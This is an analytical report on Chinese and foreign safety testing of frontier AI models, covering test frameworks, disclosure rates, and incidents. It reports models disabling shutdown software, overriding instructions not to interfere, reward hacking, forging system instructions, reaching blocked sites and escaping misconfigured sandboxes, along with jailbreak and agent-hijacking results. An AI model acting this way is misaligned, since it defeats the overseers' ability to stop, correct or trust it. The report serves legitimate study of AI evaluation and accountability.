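A foreign official looking for a Chinese partner would probably start with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to UK AISI and CAISI. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it did not appear to be set up to test models.

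CnAISDA is better described as a "network", the last word of its Chinese name, than as an "association". It links existing institutions, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and colleagues think this spares the government from having to choose one of them. Its address is at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Later in 2025, the same researchers wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official at the state economic planner has confirmed that the government backs it, but the exact relationship is unclear.

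The association's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks, and applying them would require testing models. CnAISDA may have taken on more work since 2025, but the 2026 tests described below come from one of its members and from two groups outside government.

### CAICT

CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It works with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the same ministry guides, to persuade companies to take part in its tests.

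CAICT's first safety benchmark, from April 2024, was fairly ambitious, with tests for a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The published results then narrowed. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, notes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the early 2025 update covered only hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

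He later found that he had missed a more serious test. In July 2025 CAICT assessed 15 open-source models for writing code: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

CAICT published the detailed results that November, and the models did poorly. When testers without expertise described an attack in words and asked for a program to carry it out, they got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. According to AI Safety in China, 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. Models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced attack prompts. When testers supplied code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted 53.7% of the time. The models would probably have done more harm if their refusal training had been removed.

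CAICT was therefore willing to find Chinese models unsafe, but ChinAI reports that most of the results are anonymous. A company choosing a coding model from the list could not use them to avoid the two high-risk ones, and outside researchers could not retest those two to check the rating. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 when a joint test with the payments company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning. But when a model's rate of harmful answers rose by 200% under attack, CAICT identified it only as a domestic reasoning model released in 2025. Neither newsletter reports any order to fix or withdraw the high-risk coding models.

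CAICT is also the think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the underlying technology. Data leaks from chatbots therefore rank above an AI escaping human control, because leaks already happen. This is a sensible way to allocate effort as long as someone keeps the likelihoods up to date. Ten months later, the national standards committee's Framework 3.0 already cited reported cases of models evading control. CAICT's report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The newsletter called this surprising, since CAICT's president had previously stressed those risks.

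Version 2.0 of the benchmark, which CAICT released in February 2026, adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, along with tests for agents. The first results of the year covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

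CAICT scheduled its 2026 round of tests for June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise results afterwards. Companies choose whether to register, so a developer that expects to do badly can stay out. This matters most for closed and unreleased models, since CAICT can download the rest.

CAICT's work can lead to fixes when the problem is an ordinary software flaw. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through China in early 2026, CAICT and researchers from two universities disclosed a vulnerability in it and supplied a patch. The national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security also issued warnings within weeks. Chinese institutions evidently have a working routine for software vulnerabilities, but there is no sign yet of a comparable routine for a model that deceives its testers or has dangerous knowledge of pathogens.

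### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Testing by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is much closer to what Western evaluators mean by a dangerous-capability evaluation. In July 2025, the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with test results.

For each risk, the framework defines a red line, which marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line, which is an early warning. Evaluators set the lines by considering where people will use the model, who might cause the harm and which abilities they would need. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and is suitable for routine use with monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is under control.

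In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) tested 18 named models. Six were from Alibaba, two were from DeepSeek, and the other ten were from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The tasks included breaking into servers to find hidden text, spotting mistakes in biological laboratory protocols, and copying the model's own weights and software onto another machine without human help. The laboratory also tested for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly in a test to hide what it can do.

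No model crossed a red line, but the results varied by risk:

- Cyberattacks: every model stayed below the yellow line.
- Uncontrolled AI research, where a model appears to pursue its developer's goal but secretly pursues another: every model stayed below the yellow line.
- Self-replication: most models were green, but some reasoning models were yellow.
- Deception and scheming: most models were green, again with some reasoning models in yellow.
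- Persuasion and manipulation: most models were yellow.
- Biology and chemistry: the laboratory could not rule out that most models were yellow.
- Collusion, which it tested by having several agents cooperate in fraud: it assigned no zone.

The result for biology and chemistry is less conclusive than a yellow rating. The tests measured the models' knowledge and whether they refused to share it, and the laboratory said it would need detailed threat modelling to conclude more. It also reported that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion had gradually declined in newer models.

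The design is decent by international standards. The laboratory used Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, for some of its work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the laboratory's choice of risks and methods had moved closer to British and American practice. The laboratory ran the same tests on Chinese and Western models and named them all, so other researchers can check the results, which they mostly cannot do with CAICT's.

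The results are also old. The laboratory included only models available by 10 July 2025, and none from Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax or ByteDance, so its reassuring result on cyberattacks is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The results from PACEbench, a later cyberattack benchmark, are also dated. The laboratory built it with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and tried it on seven frontier models. None got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat, but that was before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

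The laboratory can advise a developer to suspend a model, but its framework does not oblige DeepSeek or Alibaba to comply. The laboratory is more likely to influence developers through standards. In March 2026 National Technical Committee 260 created a working group on AI safety, with the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, as chair and Wei Kai of CAICT as a vice-chair. Both men are also among CnAISDA's leaders, so some of the people who run China's tests now help to write its standards. At the first meeting, Zhou called for work to anticipate frontier risks and explore whether countries could recognise each other's evaluation results. The committee's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails, human-like chatbots and data protection, but not dangerous-capability evaluation as such.

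### Concordia AI

Concordia AI also runs its own programme, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The announcement, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. According to the announcement, Concordia AI built the platform because developers' assessments of their own models lack common standards and independent verification, and one-off tests by outsiders do not track changes over time.

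The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform a few weeks earlier, so a change in method may explain part of the rise. The platform also covers American companies, so the trend is not evidence about Chinese developers alone.

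Concordia AI cannot make a developer respond, but People's Daily and a Xinhua newspaper have covered its platform. Officials who read the coverage will at least know that someone in China measures these risks.

### Fangcun's test of DeepSeek

Fangcun AI, a young Beijing company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran the most detailed Chinese test of a single recent model. In October 2026 it put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations of whether an agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, calls this an unusual case of a Chinese group publicly assessing a Chinese model.

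Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API and said that DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or private access. Testing ran from 4 to 25 October, but the model came out on the 17th, so Fangcun presumably spent the first two weeks on the earlier versions it used for comparison.

The new model did better than those versions in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. The results on shutdown were mixed. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that a shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when also explicitly instructed to allow it.

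This suggests that the model can accept being switched off but does not do so by default. Fangcun's researchers attribute this to the model's "drive to finish the job", which they write "can still override caution". In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The 2% figure suggests that adding a sentence about shutdown to every set of instructions would mostly work. But operators could forget to add it, so it is a weaker safeguard than a model that permits shutdown without the sentence.

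Neither percentage measures how often this would happen in ordinary use. Fangcun built the scenarios to provoke the behaviour, and it cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. Disabling a script on a test machine is also far from escaping human control. The test is best seen as a check on one basic safeguard, which did not work reliably.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, was tactful in the state-run Global Times, saying the aim was to highlight problems common to large models rather than ones specific to DeepSeek. He also said the industry increasingly needs third parties to act as intermediaries. Fangcun may have a commercial interest in that view, since it is developing its own products. Still, his friendly interview in a state newspaper suggests that private companies can publish criticism of a national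 champion's safety record, at least when they phrase it carefully.

### What the developers have promised

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached others. Signatories promised to set red lines for dangerous capabilities and to say what they would do if a model crossed one.

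That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic version drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about capabilities and limitations, and to create internal structures for safety. The Chinese text covers data security and open-source models more fully than the Seoul one, but Singer notes that it lacks Seoul's focus on red lines. He suggests that the government did not want to appear to be holding AI back while counting on it for growth. The omission weakens the promise considerably, because a company could test a model, find a serious danger and publish the weights without breaking its promise, provided it was open about the result.

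One reason to take these pledges more seriously than similar ones elsewhere is that recommendations the alliance's working groups made in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But nearly two years after the 2024 commitments, no binding rule on dangerous capabilities has followed. Companies renewed the commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, with slightly more on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not join. Thirteen companies signed a separate set of commitments on agents in February 2026.

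AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it called compliance elsewhere patchy as well. The commitments mainly required each signatory to publish a frontier safety policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists five companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks, none of them Chinese: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute thinks those frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. But they let outsiders hold a company to what it wrote, which is why people could criticise Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause.

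The closest Chinese equivalent is Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which no developer is bound to follow. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with public tests spanning cyberattacks, biology and loss of control (The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). Concordia AI's briefings mention some smaller steps in the autumn of 2026: a staged release for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and an effort by Moonshot to make Kimi less useful for cyberattacks.

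Chinese labs' poor record on testing for catastrophic risks seems better explained by their approach to safety than by a lack of resources. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that they generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own, and the rules they must follow do not mention these risks. Several people who spoke to its researchers argued that American restrictions on chips leave the labs with less computing power for safety tests. That may be partly true of the evaluations that need the most computing. But Fangcun ran 34 evaluations through a public interface, without free computing from DeepSeek, so a company that trains frontier models could surely run as many.

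### Is there really no evaluator?

Organizations in China do test models for catastrophic risks, so the strong claim that Chinese developers answer to no evaluator at all is wrong here too, if it means that nobody there tests for them. A ministry's institute rated two models from leading companies as high risk. A state laboratory tested DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models for self-replication and deception, and a private company published DeepSeek's shutdown test results within weeks of the model's release.

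The claim holds up much better if it is about accountability. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fangcun tested models that were already public, and CAICT's July 2025 test covered open-source models. No developer is known to have given any of the five testers an unreleased model for such a test, whereas OpenAI has given one to Apollo Research. No law requires developers to take part, and none is known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of the results.

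The government may know more than the public does. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming. She said they depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". If companies report dangerous findings privately, officials could respond without outsiders noticing. This form of accountability would rely on the developer to run the test and report an unwelcome result.

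Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, and that China has a similar problem across its ministries and agencies. The split in responsibility is particularly obvious in China, where the CAC can block a chatbot but tests mainly for content, while the organisations that test for deception and self-replication get access to a model only after its release.

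## What do Chinese developers disclose about tests and accidents?

Chinese testers outside the companies generally see a model only after its release, so outsiders depend mostly on what the developer publishes to learn what happened before then. *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, an October 2026 report by SemiAnalysis, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun. It found published safety results for 31 of the models, or 3.6%. Only nine models had results by the day they launched.

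SemiAnalysis was taking a side in the argument over whether AI companies should slow down, as the title of its piece shows. But it was fairly careful about the limits of its count, more so than some of the headlines that followed.

### How SemiAnalysis counted

Companies built 741 of the 857 models for products and 116 for research, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic summary of the method. The researchers recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether its weights were public. They then searched its model card, launch notes and technical report for a safety result.

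SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it was a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model's harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A company's report that its model refused 97% of harmful requests would count, but a statement that it had tested the model rigorously would not. In a general document, DeepSeek says that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems for managing risk. SemiAnalysis left this out because none of it can be tied to a particular model.

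*Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the report, adds that results for 16 of the 31 models came after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Combined with the totals Reuters reported, these figures give the following breakdown.

| Published safety result | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| After launch | 16 | 1.9% |
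| Result found, timing unclear | 6 | 0.7% |
| Neither a qualifying result nor "none found" | 13 | 1.5% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Total | 857 | 100% |

Press accounts don't explain the 13 models in the fourth row. Their developers probably published either a safety statement too general to count or a result that the researchers could not match to one version.

A delay of six weeks matters most for open-weight models, because by then people have downloaded copies that the developer cannot fix.

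The threshold for a safety result was also low, since one privacy or toxicity score was enough. Of the nine documents published by launch day, only four described how the model responds to harmful or manipulative requests, and only three included tests of cyberattack abilities or biological risks. Reasoning models did little better than the rest, as 93% had no published safety result.

### How much the 3.6% proves

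The share depends heavily on what counts as a release. Developers often publish a model in several sizes, with variants for coding or conversation, and test the largest one most thoroughly. SemiAnalysis did not apply the largest model's results to the smaller ones, so a family of eight models with an excellent report on only the largest would count as one disclosure and seven failures to disclose.

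If the average family had eight models and each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, there would be about 107 families, and 29% of them would have a published result, compared with 3.6% of individual models. But only about 8% of families would have had one at launch. Leaving out the research models would raise the 3.6% only to 4.2%, even if all 31 results concerned product models. The 3.6% figure therefore probably exaggerates the problem, but the finding that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results by launch day holds even under these generous assumptions.

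SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank the companies, because they name and count their versions differently. The same problem affects any comparison with American companies, for which SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure. American companies also release small and experimental models, and a count going back to 2021 would include many from a time when hardly anyone published such tests, so their share would surely be well below 100%. Chinese and American companies do differ, however, in what they publish about their newest flagship models. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some major launches, and since January California has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model.

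The count also does not show that Chinese developers skip testing. Baptista, who covered the report for Reuters, stressed that it measures what companies publish, not whether they tested their models internally. There is good evidence that they do test without publishing, because some of the 813 models with no published result must have gone through the security assessment that the CAC requires before a public launch.

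It is harder to know whether the companies privately run dangerous-capability evaluations, which the CAC's assessment does not require. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* raised this question in December 2025, when DeepSeek released V3.2 with a report that mentioned no safety tests. Transformer wrote that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and that DeepSeek might have run tests privately, but outsiders had no way to find out. This uncertainty also lets American companies cite an apparently careless Chinese competitor as a reason to hurry.

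SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a frontier text model covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This is the most useful finding in its report, and it does not depend on the 857. Counting variants differently would not change it, and a company could refute it by producing a single document. The standard is demanding, since a developer that published excellent tests of only one danger would still fail it. But evaluators in both countries worry most about these three dangers, and a reader deciding whether to trust a new flagship model would want to know about all of them.

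### The fullest disclosures

DeepSeek released its most detailed safety material in September 2025, as a supplement to its *Nature* paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo et al., 2025). This safety report gives results on public safety benchmarks and DeepSeek's own test questions, compares R1 with rival models, and covers several languages and jailbreak attempts.

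DeepSeek's researchers rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They acknowledged that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning could make those plans more workable. They also warned that anyone could fine-tune the public weights and weaken the protections. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's technical papers report a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, a figure the company would have left out if it had wanted only good publicity.

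DeepSeek says that a separate "risk control system" deals with much of the problem, but that system does not come with the downloaded weights. Researchers at the China Media Project report in Lingua Sinica that they tried a simple jailbreak on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running, and got accurate instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives in about five minutes. The refusals plainly failed, though the claim that the instructions were accurate deserves some caution because it comes from media researchers.

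The R1 report has two other weaknesses. It came out about eight months after the weights, too late to affect the decision to release them. It also mainly measures what R1 will say, so it is closer to the CAC's content test than to a test of whether the model could help a novice build a weapon.

DeepSeek was less forthcoming about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that some web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added any in the final phase of pre-training. Stanford's researchers found that DeepSeek had clarified where the data for another model, V3, came from, but they still could not tell which material the company had itself gathered from the web and which it had taken from existing datasets.

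Z.ai came closer to a proper pre-release process with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests of hacking ability, and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models best at exploiting software flaws. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) counts the staged release among the most significant frontier safety moves by a Chinese developer so far.

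Z.ai gave outsiders two weeks with a model before releasing its weights, and so met the first condition for answering to an evaluator, at least for one kind of risk. Two weeks is enough time to find some serious problems, and perhaps to warn the people who maintain vulnerable software. But once Z.ai released the weights under a permissive licence, anyone could use the model's hacking abilities without registering. SemiAnalysis judged that GLM-5.3 came closer than any of the other models to having a published dangerous-capability evaluation, but the scores don't cover biology or loss of control.

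### What developers admit in their technical papers

Developers sometimes disclose more about accidents in their technical papers than in publications they label as safety. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), searched Chinese labs' 2026 papers for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

He found that all the labs were struggling with reward hacking, which is when a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its trainers intended. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Agents that can use a computer have many more ways to cheat, such as looking for the answers online or tampering with the program that marks their work. Alibaba's Qwen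 team concluded in June that no patch will get rid of the problem, because long training towards an imperfect goal always produces it.

The labs differ a good deal in what they admit:

- DeepSeek was the most open. Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems.
- Z.ai and Xiaomi reported agents that used network access available in their sandboxes to look for answers outside the test.
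- Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". It did not mention any tendency to leave the sandbox.
- MiniMax described reward hacking in mathematical proofs and realistic chatbots, but did not say whether its agents had tried to escape. Colville calls it the most opaque.

In late September, Alibaba's AI group also tested Qwen3.8 alongside its rivals: Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and models built by Anthropic and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 showed the strongest tendency to look for answers outside the sandbox, but Qwen3.8 tried to get out as well. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, so the result is evidence of the models' inclinations more than of the danger. Alibaba has an obvious interest in a rival coming out worst, but that interest might also have led it to omit its own model's attempts, which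 it reported.

None of the papers describes a model breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming another organisation's systems. Colville adds that no outside evaluator has produced evidence of such a case. ASPI is often highly critical of Beijing, so its analyst had little reason to overlook one. But developers select what goes into these papers, and the authorities could discourage them from including an embarrassing accident. DeepSeek, the most open company, reports forged instructions and crashed systems, and its competitors may have had similar failures without disclosing them.

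### Would an accident become known?

Chinese law already requires companies to report serious accidents to the government. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial office of the CAC. Operators of critical infrastructure have less time. As Colville explains, the measures do not require companies to inform the public.

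The measures apply to cybersecurity in general, and they cover some AI accidents more clearly than others. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would probably have to report it. If a model disabled a monitoring program on a developer's own test machine without harming anyone, the developer might reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. Evaluators would want to know about the second case too, because it could be an early sign of accidents like the first.

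For serious incidents, though, the Chinese rules are in some ways stronger than the American ones. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said in December 2025 that binding rules on incident reporting and content labels, along with voluntary standards, gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports both this finding and the poor overall grades the reviewers gave those companies. In the United States, California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the federal mandate of October 2026 specifies no penalty. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July, would require all frontier developers to report such incidents, according to Hashim in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

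American developers have disclosed several intrusions by their agents this year, but they were not always the first to report them. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 1* that OpenAI had lowered the model's cyber safeguards for a test, left it unsupervised and took a week to realise what had happened. OpenAI therefore could not have warned anyone during that week, even if it was willing to.

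Anthropic appears to have come forward without a victim or a journalist forcing it to. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, which may well have prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. It also told the State Department about the visa applications that one of its models had submitted.

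OpenAI's later record is mixed. In September it disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. The same month, Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. It is unclear whether OpenAI alerted the Australian authorities or they found the breach themselves.

Voluntary disclosure works moderately well in the United States, with help from victims who are free to speak. A Chinese developer would be under less pressure both to disclose voluntarily and from victims speaking out. According to the summary of Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, thinks China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would "shut the door rather than share what happened" after a major security incident.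 Colville similarly points to a decline in public information about emergencies under Xi Jinping. These arguments draw on other kinds of disaster, and no comparable AI accident has tested them, but they are plausible, particularly if the victim were a Chinese company or government office.

A foreign victim would be much harder to silence. If a Chinese agent attacked a company in Germany, that company could announce it, as Hugging Face did, but it might not know whom to blame. Hugging Face investigated the attack with the help of a Chinese model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations piece *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*. But OpenAI identified the agents as its own, and a Chinese developer could keep such knowledge to itself or share it only with the CAC. If the model was open-weight, the victim would also have to work out whether the developer or somebody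 with a downloaded copy had been running it.

This makes the lack of known Chinese accidents weak evidence that none have happened. It would be stronger evidence if Chinese developers routinely announced small accidents, because outsiders could then expect to hear about large ones. DeepSeek's paper is a start, but it describes in general terms, and after the event, what happened during development.

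### When outsiders report a problem

Two recent cases, both involving Moonshot, show how outside findings reach a Chinese developer. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard found it could jailbreak two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The jailbroken models discussed biological weapons and assassinations, and offered recommendations and ideas of their own. Mindgard also said that a jailbroken K2.6 might let hackers run code on connected computers and reach the internet.

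Mindgard did not establish whether any of the weapons information would work, so the case is stronger evidence of weak safeguards than of dangerous knowledge. Ghosh, writing in the Indian newspaper Mint, summarises the BBC's report and says Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review, was discussing the findings with Mindgard, and welcomed third-party testing. This was a sensible answer, but it reached the public through a journalist. It is unclear how much Moonshot had told Mindgard before the BBC took an interest, or what the internal review found.

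The other case began in August with a test by Frontier Security, which Colville describes as an American start-up. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that Kimi K3 escaped a secure test environment in Britain and reached the internet. A computer program generated the entry, and "escaped" is probably too strong. Colville says that the testers had misconfigured the sandbox, which left some websites open to the model. Kimi K3 then went straight to one of them, GitHub. The OECD classified the event as a hazard because it caused no harm.

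Kimi K3 therefore did not defeat a working barrier. Z.ai, Xiaomi and DeepSeek had already reported the same behavior in their own models, but Moonshot left it out of its account of Kimi K3. Frontier Security could supply the missing information because Moonshot had made the model available to the public. Nobody outside Moonshot could have done so during training, when, by Moonshot's own account, Kimi K3 was already crashing the company's systems.

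## What have foreign evaluators found in Chinese models?

Mindgard and Frontier Security each reported one kind of problem with Moonshot's models. CAISI and UK AISI have tested Chinese models more broadly and compared them with American models on the same tasks. Their results put the best Chinese open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind the American frontier. The Chinese models rarely refuse to help with hacking, although CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted manipulation better than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested.

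### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

Some of the tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions, for example in an email the agent will read, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details, all in a simulated environment. The ratio alone doesn't show how dangerous the agents are, because it could describe agents that obey attackers 6% of the time, which would be worrying, or 60% of the time, which would make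 them unusable.

The jailbreaking results were worse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed harmful answers in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights, so its tests left out the "risk control system" that DeepSeek runs on its own service. That could explain part of the gap. But gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, and if its result was in the 5 to 12% range, refusal training alone can make a model far harder to jailbreak with prompts than R1-0528 was.

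Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a good reason to ask whether CAISI chose tests that suited American companies. There is some evidence that it was careful and wasn't only trying to flatter them. CAISI searched the transcripts of one hacking benchmark, Cybench, for cheating, and published what it found. OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the answer online in three cases and its o3 in one, but there were no cases involving DeepSeek's models.

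That November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The published evaluation covers abilities and political content but does not test safeguards.

Kimi K2 Thinking matched the best American models at mathematics but was much weaker at hacking. It scored 93.1% on a set of problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, slightly above GPT-5 and well above Opus 4. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, it scored 50.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 both scored around 66%. On the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, it scored 40.0%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5% and even gpt-oss scored 49.5%.

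### How capable is GLM-5.2?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and published the findings nine days later (CAISI, 2026). This was much faster than the release of the early R1 results, which the Commerce Department had held for months.

The full account, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), describes a test that needed nothing from Z.ai beyond the public weights. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to use for its customers. To check for mistakes in its set-up, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not available to the general public. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

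| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
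| CTF-Archive Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score so close to full marks in mathematics and science that the tests barely distinguish them. The differences appear in longer and harder tasks. PortBench is particularly useful because CAISI keeps it private, so no developer can have trained a model on its questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no hacking, hijacking or safeguard results for GLM-5.2.

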